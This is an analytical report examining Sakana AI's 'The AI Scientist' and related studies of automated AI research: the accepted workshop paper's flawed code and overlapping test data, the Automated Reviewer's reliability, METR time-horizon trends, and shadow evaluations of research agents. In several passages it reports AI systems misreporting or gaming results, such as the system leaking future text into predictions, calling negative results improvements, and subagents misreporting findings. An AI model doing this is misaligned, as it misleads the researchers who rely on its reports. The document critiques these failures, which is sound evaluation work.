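The team ran about ten attempts and twelve write-ups for each idea it kept. Doing the same for all 161 ideas would have taken about 1,600 attempts and produced about 2,000 manuscripts, which would take one person about a year of full-time work to read at an hour each. Much of the "greater total cost" would therefore be reading time, unless software could select the papers. There is some evidence that it could. With its prompt adjusted to a workshop's standard, the team's Automated Reviewer also put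 only the accepted paper above the acceptance threshold, though it was judging just three papers that people had already picked.

The people who picked the submissions did not choose especially well. Both rejected papers went to reviewers with unresolved citations, and the label-noise paper also repeated figures. The last check should have caught both faults. One reviewer thought the label-noise paper was still a late draft. The paper also discussed results from a technique that its code never ran. Lu and colleagues credit all three submissions with "experimental rigor" and "professional presentation", but the team's own reviews rated the presentation of both rejected papers as poor.

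This makes human taste a less likely explanation for the one success. But if these were the best of seven write-ups and the best of six, the system's typical output must have been even worse.

### What $140 pays for

Clune's estimate of $140 is most likely the cost of one run, since Scientific American gives it together with the 15-hour limit for a single paper. The magazine doesn't break the estimate down, and it is unclear whether it includes computer time as well as the fees for using the models.

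If each attempt cost $140, the eight attempts behind the accepted paper cost about $1,100 and all 30 attempts cost $4,200. The larger figure is a better estimate of the cost of one acceptance, because the team could not know in advance which of its three ideas would succeed. Giving all 161 ideas the same number of attempts, as in the reply about filtering, would have cost about $225,000. These figures are rough because they leave out the cost of extra write-ups and unused ideas.

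All of these cost figures leave out the people who adjusted the prompts, read the manuscripts and checked the code. Still, $4,200 is cheap next to the semester of a graduate student's time in Schneider's comparison, so computing costs are not the weak point in the case for automation. Reading a dozen manuscripts and inspecting the code for every submission could easily cost a company as much as the runs, and cheaper models would not reduce that expense.

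### A negative result from a faulty test

The accepted paper is about compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A person who can work out 3+4 and 7×2 can also work out 3×2, but neural networks often fail at this. The AI Scientist proposed adding a penalty during training to push a network towards representing expressions in terms of their parts.

It used a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time. An LSTM of this kind first turns each symbol into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for that symbol wherever it appears. It then uses the embedding to update its hidden state, a running summary of everything it has read so far. The paper gives the quantity to minimise in training as

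L = E + λ × mean of ‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖²

where E is the error in the network's answers, hₜ is the hidden state after symbol number t, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty discourages large changes in the hidden state from one symbol to the next. The idea was that the network would then build up its representation of an expression by adding one part after another, which is a simple form of compositionality.

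The system trained the network on 1,000 arithmetic expressions and tested it on 200. Without the penalty, the network got about 84% of the test answers right. Raising λ reduced the penalty term, as it should, but accuracy stayed the same or fell. The network also did worse when the data contained more kinds of operators. The paper concludes that the penalty did not help and may have conflicted with the main aim of training.

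Yamada and colleagues then read the code and found that the experiment was not the one in the paper. The program applies the penalty to the embeddings, while the paper's formula and text refer to hidden states. This is more than a slip in terminology. For the expression 3+4, the penalty in the code amounts to

½ (‖e₊ − e₃‖² + ‖e₄ − e₊‖²)

where e₃ is the embedding of the digit 3, and so on. It is smallest when all the symbols have the same embedding, and a network in that state cannot tell 3+4 from 7×2. The network can also reduce the penalty by shrinking all the embeddings and enlarging the weights that come after them, which changes nothing of substance. Neither has anything to do with compositional structure. The paper's hypothesis about hidden states therefore remains untested, even though the submission had passed the team's check that the code matched the idea.

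A worse problem was that test expressions could also appear in the training data. The paper describes the 200 test expressions as "not seen during training", but the code did not exclude training expressions from the test set. For both sets, it drew two digits from 1 to 9 and one operator at random. Yamada and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times with addition and multiplication, and report that on average about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set.

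The 57% figure probably understates the overlap. Two digits and two operators allow only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 different expressions. The chance that any one of them is missing from 1,000 random draws is (161/162)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so nearly every test question should also have appeared in training. The 57% seems to come from counting each shared expression only once, since 200 random draws contain about 115 different expressions, or 57.5% of 200. With four operators there are 324 expressions, and about 95% of the test questions would still be repeats.

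The test measured how well the network had memorized the answers it was trained on, and hardly measured generalization. Even a penalty that greatly improved generalization might not have changed the score.

Errors of this kind are especially damaging to a negative result, because when a method fails to help, readers can't tell from the result whether the idea or the experiment was bad. This workshop had asked for negative results, and Sakana AI defended choosing it by pointing out that science suffers when researchers publish only their successes. That is right, but a negative result is useful only if the experiment could have shown a benefit if there was one.

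The run produced one striking result, which the paper gets wrong. The system had also tried adding attention, a mechanism that lets a network weight some parts of its input more than others. According to the text, accuracy was similar with and without attention, but the paper's own figure shows 100% accuracy with it. Yamada and colleagues reran the comparison and got 100% with attention and 85% without. When they used the numbers 10 to 19 instead of single digits, they got 56% with attention and 0% without. A researcher who noticed such a gap would at least have followed it up.

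The paper also has smaller errors. It cites a 2016 textbook by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues for the LSTM instead of the 1997 paper by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber that introduced it. Sakana AI called citation errors of this kind "embarrassing". Several settings in the appendix do not match the code, and one caption describes falling accuracy under a graph of rising error.

Two of the three workshop reviewers allowed the team to publish their reviews. One gave the paper a 7 and wrote that the authors "define a good baseline and ablate their method well against it". This reviewer also described the penalty as acting on the hidden state, which repeats the paper's mistake. The other gave it a 6 and chose a confidence rating that meant the reviewer had quite likely not understood central parts of the paper.

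Both reviewers made sensible criticisms. The first asked why the penalty should help at all and suggested trying a Transformer, and the second asked for experiments on other tasks. Neither mentioned the attention result or the wrong credit for the LSTM, although both errors were visible in the paper. They would have needed the code to find out that the penalty acted on the embeddings. The overlap was also hard to see from the paper, though a suspicious reader might have wondered how 1,200 short expressions could avoid repeats, since single digits allow so few.

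Human authors make mistakes like these too, and reviewers who work only from the text would miss them just as easily. Nobody has checked how many of the workshop's other papers had equally bad faults, so the defects do not prove that the system's paper was worse than the others. But they weaken the acceptance as evidence about improving AI. A company that wants a better training method needs the experiment to be right, and a well-written paper with a flawed experiment could lead it to drop a good method or adopt a useless one. Yamada and colleagues still judged the paper "technically sound", which is hard to reconcile with what they had found in its code.

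### How little three submissions can show

Suppose that each paper has the same chance p of acceptance and that the decisions are independent. The chance that three submissions bring one acceptance or none is then

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)²

At the workshop's overall acceptance rate of 70%, this comes to 0.027 + 0.189, or about 22%. An average submitter would do this badly more than one time in five, so the two rejections do not show that the system is below average, nor does the one acceptance show that it is close to average (see the table).

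| Chance that any one paper passes | Exactly one of three passes | At least one of three passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 27% |
| 33% | 44% | 70% |
| 50% | 38% | 88% |
| 70% | 19% | 97% |

One acceptance in three submissions is slightly more likely for a submitter whose papers pass 10% of the time than for one whose papers pass 70% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true acceptance rate runs from about 1% to 91%. The accepted paper's rank in the top 45% adds little evidence, because the best of three papers drawn at random from the pool would rank that high about 83% of the time.

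These calculations also treat the system and the people who selected its papers as one submitter. The rate for an unselected write-up could be far lower. Suppose only 3% of write-ups were good enough, and people always recognised a good one. The chance of finding at least one among 24 would still be 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

A larger sample would have distinguished between the possibilities. With twenty papers, the team could have taken eleven or more acceptances as a sign of an average submitter, and ten or fewer as a sign of one whose papers pass a third of the time. Either conclusion would have been wrong less than 5% of the time. But twenty AI-generated papers would have made up a third of everything the workshop reviewed, and reviewing them would have been a lot of work for volunteers.

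Even a single acceptance refutes the claim that a system like this could never get a paper past specialist reviewers, and this one was achieved with models from 2024.

### Carl and Zochi

Lu and colleagues compare their experiment with two others from about the same time, by Autoscience's system Carl and Intology's Zochi. They report that people wrote the related-work sections of Carl's papers and edited other parts by hand. Carl's papers went to a "Tiny Papers" track, which had a lower bar than an ordinary workshop. On average, the reviewers recommended rejection, but the organisers accepted the papers because they wanted the track to be inclusive. Intology presents Zochi's work as a collaboration between people and AI, in which people steered the experiments and made the figures. Neither system is openly available, so outsiders cannot easily check how much else people did.

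This account comes from a competitor, and the way it measures human involvement favours The AI Scientist. Lu and colleagues count editing and steering, but not choosing three papers from 161 ideas and 37 write-ups. They also leave out Intology's claim that Zochi had a paper accepted at a main conference. By their own judgment, none of The AI Scientist's three papers reached that level.

Which record is more impressive depends on the purpose. The AI Scientist has the better case for having automated science, because that claim requires a paper that people did not touch. If Intology's account is right, Zochi's result matters more to a company that wants better AI sooner, since such a company has no reason to turn down help from its own researchers.

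## Whether rising paper scores predict better research

Lu and colleagues rely on an AI judge, the Automated Reviewer, to measure whether The AI Scientist is improving, because three workshop submissions cannot show this. The judge's scores rose when the system wrote papers with newer foundation models or larger budgets for experiments. This probably shows that newer models carry out a project more competently. It is weaker evidence that the science is better, because the team validated the judge on a different task, predicting which human-written papers a conference would accept.

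### Five reviews by one model

The Automated Reviewer runs on o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. It extracts a paper's text from the PDF and passes it to the model with the review guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. The model scores the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, gives an overall score from 1 to 10, rates its own confidence, lists strengths and weaknesses, and recommends accepting or rejecting the paper.

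The software repeats this five times with the same model and prompt, so the reviews differ only because a language model's output is partly random. The model then writes a meta-review in the role of area chair, the person at a conference who weighs the reviews and decides. Combining five reviews evens out random variation but cannot remove a mistake that o4-mini makes every time, whereas five human reviewers would at least know different things.

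Lu and colleagues wanted the Automated Reviewer to work from the finished paper, as human reviewers usually do, so it does not read the code or the experiment records. It also does not search the literature, so it judges originality from what its underlying model learned in training. Adding a vision model to examine the figures did not make its decisions more accurate.

### How well it predicts conference decisions

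The team tested the reviewer on 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2024. ICLR publishes its decisions, so o4-mini's training data may include some of them. The team therefore added papers from 2025, after the training data ended.

For the human comparison, Lu and colleagues used a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The team treated one committee's decisions as correct and counted how often the other agreed. The first committee accepted 206 of 764 papers. The second accepted only 99 of those 206, along with 96 of the 558 that the first had rejected, so human peer review is itself a noisy standard.

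| Measure | What it means | Human committee | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that match | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the share of accepted papers and the share of rejected papers classified correctly | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| F1 score | Combines precision and recall, as explained below | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
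| AUC | Chance that a random accepted paper ranks above a random rejected one | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| False positive rate | Share of rejected papers that the reviewer would have accepted | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| False negative rate | Share of accepted papers that the reviewer would have rejected | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Sakana AI bases its statement that the Automated Reviewer "matches human performance" on balanced accuracy and the F1 score. Balanced accuracy is a fair choice because it does not depend on how many papers a conference accepts. But it averages two kinds of error, rejecting good papers and accepting bad ones, and people mostly make the first while the Automated Reviewer mostly makes the second. The human committee rejected about half of the papers that the other committee accepted, and accepted few that the other committee rejected. The Automated Reviewer rejects few of the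 papers that ICLR accepted, but accepts nearly half of those that ICLR rejected. At these rates, it would have accepted about 58% of the 2017–2024 papers, while ICLR accepted 35%.

The F1 score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where the precision P is the share of the reviewer's acceptances that are right, and the recall R is the share of accepted papers that it finds. Unlike balanced accuracy, F1 rises when a larger part of the pool deserves acceptance. In the NeurIPS experiment that part was 27%, against 35% in the older ICLR sample. A program that accepted every one of those ICLR papers would have had an F1 of 0.52, which also beats the human committee. If the Automated Reviewer made errors at the same rates on the NeurIPS pool, its F1 would fall from 0.62 to about 0.54. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two pools could explain why their reviewer came out ahead.

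Plain accuracy flatters it least. On the older papers it got 65% of decisions right, the same as a program that rejects everything.

### What an acceptance is worth

If 30 of 100 papers deserve acceptance, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 25 of them and about 31 of the other 70, so 44% of its acceptances would be right. A human committee would accept fewer papers of both kinds, and 55% of its acceptances would be right. Both percentages would be far lower if good papers were rare.

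| Papers that deserve acceptance | Reviewer | Right acceptances | Wrong acceptances | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | Automated Reviewer | 24.9 | 31.5 | 44% |
| 30 of 100 | Human committee | 14.4 | 11.9 | 55% |
| 5 of 100 | Automated Reviewer | 4.2 | 42.8 | 9% |
| 5 of 100 | Human committee | 2.4 | 16.2 | 13% |

The lower rows are closer to what a laboratory that generates papers in bulk would face. If 5% of the roughly 2,000 manuscripts that the workshop ideas could have yielded were good, the Automated Reviewer would pass about 940, of which about 83 would be good. Halving the reading would be useful, but somebody would still have to find the good papers among the 940.

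The leniency depends partly on how the prompt is worded. When the team told o4-mini to reject a paper if unsure, its false positive rate fell to 0.18 and its false negative rate rose to 0.41. If 5 in 100 papers were good, about 15% of the papers it accepted would be good, slightly better than the human committee. When the team told it to accept if unsure, the false positive rate rose to 0.88. Changing the model had equally large effects. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 88% of the papers that the conference had accepted, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly accepted 74% of those it had rejected.

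A score of 4 from such a judge therefore has no fixed meaning. Comparisons between papers can still be informative if the model and prompt stay the same.

### From human papers to AI papers

In its announcement, Sakana AI says the reviewer scores "newly written AI papers" as reliably as people do, meaning papers about AI written by people. Using the reviewer on papers written by AI also requires assuming that the features that predict quality in human-written papers predict it in AI-written ones.

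There is good reason to doubt that rising paper scores predict better research. People who write a clear paper have often also run a careful experiment, so a judge that responds mostly to clear writing will do fairly well on human papers. That judge is less reliable on papers by language models, which write fluently whether or not the experiment worked.

Lu and colleagues had human verdicts on only three AI-written papers, the ones they submitted to a workshop. With its usual prompt, the Automated Reviewer rejected all three. This is evidence in its favor, because the team also thought that none was good enough for the main conference, and it shows that fluent text alone is not enough for acceptance. After the team recalibrated the prompt for a workshop, the Automated Reviewer accepted only the paper that the human reviewers had accepted. This would be stronger evidence if the team had settled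 on the new prompt before learning the workshop's scores. That paper's test questions also largely repeated its training data, yet both the human reviewers and the Automated Reviewer accepted it.

The team's own case study shows a similar weakness. In *Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising*, the template-based version proposed a small image-style generator with two branches, one for overall structure and one that used an enlarged version of the input to capture detail. The results improved on the baseline, but because of an error, only two dimensions of the enlarged input reached the second branch, so the enlargement had almost no effect. The paper also named the wrong hardware and reported a rise from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", although lower is better on that measure.

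The Automated Reviewer sensibly criticised the simple two-dimensional data and asked how the enlargement affected the second branch. But Lu and colleagues say it only partly captured the paper's real faults, which take some knowledge of the field to see. They suspected that the method worked for a different reason from the one the paper gave, perhaps because the two branches had specialised in different parts of the task. A company reusing the idea in a larger model would need to know which explanation was right.

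Some faults would raise a paper's score. On the language-model template, the system often "cheated" by leaking information about later text into the model's predictions, which makes the results look much better than they are. A reviewer who sees only the paper would see an impressive gain.

### Scores and release dates

Lu and colleagues plot the average score of the system's papers against the release date of the foundation model that wrote them, from GPT-4 in 2023 to models from mid-2025. Each point averages three papers for the template-based version (one per idea) and six for the template-free version (two per idea). The fitted line has an R² of 0.517, so release date accounts for about 52% of the variation in scores.

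The team reports a P value below 0.00001, which is the probability of seeing a trend this strong if release dates made no difference. The plot has 13 labelled averages. If those were the only data points, an R² of 0.517 would give a P value of about 0.006, so the team presumably counted each paper separately. Papers by one model on one idea resemble each other, and counting them as independent overstates the certainty. Even at 0.006, though, luck would be unlikely to explain the whole trend.

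The choice of models matters more. The team had also tested Llama-3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, on the template-based version. Its papers scored 1.1 to 1.3 on average, while papers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from about the same time, scored 2.9 to 3.4. Lu and colleagues do not list Llama among the models in the plot, and including it would have weakened the trend. The plot also uses one line for both versions of the system. If the newer models mostly ran in the newer scaffold, some of the rise comes from the scaffold.

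People's impressions partly support the scores. Researchers who read the template-based papers thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the best ones and GPT-4o the second best. The Automated Reviewer also scored Claude highest on all three templates, but on two of them it scored DeepSeek Coder, an open model, above GPT-4o by 0.03 and 0.14 points. It seems able to detect only large differences between models.

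The team's validation shows only that the reviewer can, to some extent, tell papers above a conference's bar from papers below it. Nearly all of the system's papers are below it. With recent models they average close to 4, which is a borderline rejection on the NeurIPS scale and, in the team's view, borderline for a workshop. The trend therefore depends on how the reviewer ranks papers that a conference would reject, and nobody has shown that it ranks those correctly. A rise from 3 to 4 could reflect sounder experiments, but it could also reflect tidier figures, fewer broken citations and a better account of the limitations.

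### Scores and the number of experiments

Paper scores also rose with the number of nodes in the tree search. Using Claude Sonnet 4, Lu and colleagues compared budgets of 4, 8, 16 and 32 nodes, divided equally between the research agenda and the ablation studies. They saved the runs after the research stage. For the smaller budgets, they considered only the first few nodes of each run, and the system reran the last stage from the best of those. The plot of the results covers only scores from 3.2 to 4.0.

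Reusing the same runs is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the budget, since the ideas stay the same, but it makes the whole comparison depend on three ideas. Each of the four points is based on 30 scores, which come from five reviews of each of six papers. Repeated reviews by the same judge give a better estimate of that judge's opinion of a paper, but no new information about what the system would write next time.

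The error bars treat the 30 scores as independent. Suppose that scores vary between papers with variance b, and between reviews of one paper with variance w. The standard error of the average is then

√(b/6 + w/30)

and not √((b + w)/30). If b and w are equal, the error bars should be about 1.7 times as long. If all the variation is between papers, they should be 2.2 times as long, and longer still if two papers on the same idea tend to score alike.

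One plausible reason scores rise is that the science gets better. With more nodes, the system can repair more failures and run more ablation studies, which make a paper more useful by testing which parts of a method matter.

Selection could also explain the rising scores. If several variants of a method are equally good and their results differ only by chance, the best of two will look, on average, about 0.6 standard deviations better than it is, and the best of 16 about 1.8. A larger search would produce more impressive results without finding a better method, a danger that Nature's editors described as p-hacking. The replication nodes should expose some of this luck if the paper reports the repeated runs. The scores alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but people who did not know the budgets could do so by reading the same papers and checking the code.

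### What agreement between AI judges shows

If one model is an unreliable judge, using several might help. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 score 75 AI-written papers from 1 to 5. They took 15 research proposals from FARS, a commercial research agent, and ran four other systems on them, including both versions of The AI Scientist. They used FARS's own papers on the same proposals as the benchmark.

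The FARS papers averaged between 2.1 and 2.5, depending on the judge. Gemini and Claude gave the lowest possible score to all 30 papers from The AI Scientist. GPT-5.4 gave papers from the template-based version an average of 1.87 and those from the newer, template-free version an average of 1.67.

These scores are a poor guide to how good The AI Scientist can be. Ravideshik and Kejriwal ran it on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and had it write three papers per proposal, then used a language model to merge them into one. Merging three half-related projects could easily make a paper incoherent. The proposals also came from the winning system.

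The study is more useful for what it shows about the judges. Gemini's and Claude's rankings of the papers had a correlation of 0.907, and Ravideshik and Kejriwal conclude that this validates automated evaluation. GPT-5.4's rankings matched theirs only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.32. But even the agreement between Gemini and Claude comes almost entirely from the gap between FARS and the other systems. Claude gave all 60 papers from the other systems a score of 1, and Gemini gave 59 of them a 1. Among the 15 FARS papers, whose scores varied more, the published scores give a correlation of only about 0.17. Gemini gave one of those papers a 1, for example, while Claude gave it a 3.

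Ratings from two strong 2026 models agreed on which group of papers was better, but hardly agreed on which papers within that group were best. The Automated Reviewer's scores also separated strong models from weak ones more clearly than they separated similar models. Agreement would not prove the judges right, because Ravideshik and Kejriwal had no human graders, and models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

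### How fast time horizons are growing

Lu and colleagues' other argument for improvement, which does not depend on an AI judge, is METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can "reliably" complete doubles every seven months.

The finding comes from *Measuring AI ability to complete long tasks*, in which Kwa and colleagues (2025) at METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. The tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems, from HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks, and from 66 shorter ones written for the purpose. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. METR's method fits a curve of roughly this form to each model's results:

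chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success, so "reliably" is the wrong word. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes.

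The estimate that horizons double every seven months was too cautious. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 report (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at seven months per doubling. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, which a seven-month doubling time would have raised to about seven hours by November 2026. Public models instead reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

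The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which the reanalysis did not test.

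Estimates of long horizons are especially uncertain because few tasks are that long, and METR often has to estimate how long people would take. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March already thought the forecasts for software were much too conservative.

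The same proportional increase in task length can also mean different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth in time horizons less impressive, but not the recent growth, which happened well above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises steadily with task length.

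Work inside a company may also be messier than a benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's trend with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the reported ones. The extrapolated horizons were estimated from a general index of AI capability rather than measured directly, so the conversion may explain some of the gap, but a gap that large would be hard to explain by conversion alone.

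### Why this helps with coding more than with choosing questions

METR's main tasks have a goal and a way to check the result. Developers can train models on such tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose results are harder to verify.

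METR (2026) saw the same division in a single model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which it reviewed before release. It judged the model a substantial step up on verifiable tasks, largely because of its performance in a contest to train a small language model quickly. The AI Scientist does similar work with its language-model template. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely. Anthropic could edit METR's text, though METR approved the final version.

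The November report also included tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That result is relevant to the Automated Reviewer, since much of a reviewer's work is scoring arguments. Still, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so the gap is not evidence of a permanent limit.

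Time horizons therefore support Lu and colleagues on failing code, the problem they raised. A model that can finish a day's programming in half of its attempts should need much less of the search budget to get a program to run.

METR's time horizons are a poor guide to the quality of the papers. In March 2025, when Sakana AI announced the workshop result, the longest horizon was about an hour, yet Jodi Schneider thought that a student might need a semester to write such a paper. The AI Scientist could still produce one because its scaffold divided the project into short steps and retried those that failed, because people chose among 24 write-ups, and because no step tested whether the conclusion was true. METR's tasks do include such a test, which someone at METR had to devise.

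A system that was better at coding would probably have applied the penalty where the accepted paper described it, and might have kept the test questions out of the training data. Better coding is less likely to have helped the system recognize that the attention result deserved a follow-up.

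## Whether AI agents can judge what is worth researching

Research judgement includes deciding which question to work on, noticing when a result deserves a follow-up, knowing when to give up on an approach and judging whether a finding holds. By late 2026, agents could propose sensible hypotheses and run the experiments, but they were much worse at recognising that an experiment was too weak to settle a question, or at starting again when an approach had failed. There are few direct tests of this judgement, and most used models that newer ones have since surpassed.

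### Choices across The AI Scientist's runs

Many of the recurring faults that Lu and colleagues found were in the system's choices more than in its coding. The system often produced very similar ideas in different runs, and its more creative ideas tended to be too hard for it to carry out. It had trouble giving the new method and the baseline the same number of parameters and the same computing time, so a method could look better only because it was larger or ran for longer. In some papers, it also described a negative result as an "improvement".

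In one run, The AI Scientist rated its own ideas so similarly that a researcher with time for only one experiment could not have used the ratings to choose it. The run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a template about grokking, in which a small network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. The seed idea was to vary the batch size, the number of examples the network processes at a time. The system then proposed varying the size of the network, the optimizer, the noise in the data, the range of attention and the encoding of the input, among other things. These are reasonable experiments, but most of them change one component and record when grokking occurs. Of the first 17 proposals, Claude gave 15 a 9 out of 10 for interestingness and the other two an 8. All but one got 8 or 9 for novelty.

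After watching The AI Scientist work, Lu and colleagues concluded that it lacked "taste", the intuition experts use to tell whether a strange result is a bug or a discovery. They thought it was good at combining known concepts, but saw no sign that it could form a hypothesis that changes how a field works.

They also report a case that points the other way, in which The AI Scientist proposed an idea very similar to one that a human team later published in a physics journal, to some acclaim. The human team carried it out better. So the system can come up with a worthwhile idea, but this is one anecdote, and it doesn't show that the system could have picked that idea out of its own list.

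There is some evidence that the system favours easy benchmarks when choosing what to test on. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had the template-free version generate 1,000 ideas without running them. When the prompt included the best published results on each benchmark, the ideas that named a benchmark tended to use ones on which existing methods already scored highly. Without those results in the prompt, the choices were more even. Success on an easy benchmark is weak evidence that a method is useful, though people under pressure to publish may well favour easy benchmarks too.

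### Beel and colleagues' test in 2025

Beel and colleagues tested the template-based version using a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so their test is now mainly of historical interest. They had it research ways to reduce the energy used by recommender systems, which are programs that suggest films or products. They supplied two ideas, and the system added ten.

In one test, The AI Scientist labelled all twelve research ideas as novel, including two that the testers had supplied and knew were not new. One of its own ideas, micro-batching, is a standard way of splitting up training data. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to papers with a median of five references, and only five of the 34 references were from 2020 or later. Four of the seven papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

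One experiment failed because of poor judgement as well as faulty code. Cross-validation estimates how good a model is by testing it on several parts of the data, and the testers had suggested saving energy by using fewer parts. The system's plan was to compare two, three, four and five parts, but it used two throughout and never reran the standard method for comparison. Its results showed the reduced method outperforming the full one. Beel and colleagues point out that this is impossible by design, since the method can only save energy. Anyone who understood the purpose of the experiment would have distrusted that result. In another paper, the system presented a fall in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as evidence of energy efficiency, although memory use had gone up.

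The system did well on cost and speed in the test. The model fees came to $42, or $6 a paper. People spent 25 hours on the project, not counting installation, or about three and a half hours a paper. Beel and colleagues estimated that an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours for a paper of this quality and an experienced researcher 10 to 20, which makes the system 3 to 11 times faster. But people spent 15 of the 25 hours writing the template, which meant deciding what the system could study and how it would measure success.

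Beel and colleagues used only one data set and one template, so the failure rate they found may not apply elsewhere. Newer models also largely avoid the coding failures. The more lasting question is whether these models would still label a familiar method as new or accept an impossible result.

### Two unpublished questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports two harder tests, called shadow evaluations, which gave a newer model a real research question and plenty of resources. The agent got a central question from a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so it could not look up the answer. The researchers who wrote that paper had spent months on the same problem, and they graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

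One question was whether it is possible to measure and adjust a language model's personas, its stable patterns of behaviour, by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for data in tables loses accuracy because the data have changed. In both cases the agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. It had web access, $3,000 for calls to Anthropic's models, separate computing credit, and six days, including a one-day extension.

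The graders gave the personas paper 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the paper on tables 1 out of 6, a strong rejection.

Both graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But the agents tested them on small data sets, many of them synthetic or picked by hand, treated a failure on these as final, and moved on to something less ambitious. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours. It never changed course in the days that remained, and wrote a paper arguing that no alarm of the requested kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called the step from a few failed signals to that conclusion "a huge leap". The personas agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but settled on one after five hours because of some basic positive results.

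The agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools. They did not start again in either run, although they had time to do so for most of the week and more than half of the model budget was unspent at the end of each run.

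The agents handled the engineering much better than people had expected. They managed rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and got past every technical obstacle except a bug in OpenClaw. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not fix. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught each error before the final draft. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a paper more convincing. The agents may even have given up attractive claims too readily.

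To check whether the poor result came from the model or the scaffold, the team repeated the test on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at its "ultra" setting, in OpenAI's scaffold, Codex. This agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. It used real data that had changed, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But its experiments were again too small to support a conclusion, and it made no new contribution.

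### How much the two rejections prove

Two papers are a very small sample. Before the test, the median estimate among twelve collaborators was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. If that were the true chance for each paper, both would fail 0.7² = 49% of the time, so the two rejections are only weak evidence against the forecast. The logs are more informative than the scores because they show how the agents failed, and a different model in a different scaffold failed in similar ways.

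The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred the approach they had already used to answer the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this. They add that some members of the core team publicly doubt that self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence, which could have affected the study's design or the reading of the logs. They published the reviews and logs so that others can check, although those for one paper had to stay private until its authors released it.

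The agents also had to submit a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. Anthropic had deliberately limited what Claude Fable 5 could do in frontier AI research, so the team could not test the company's strongest model. The team planned to repeat the tests with more papers and newer models.

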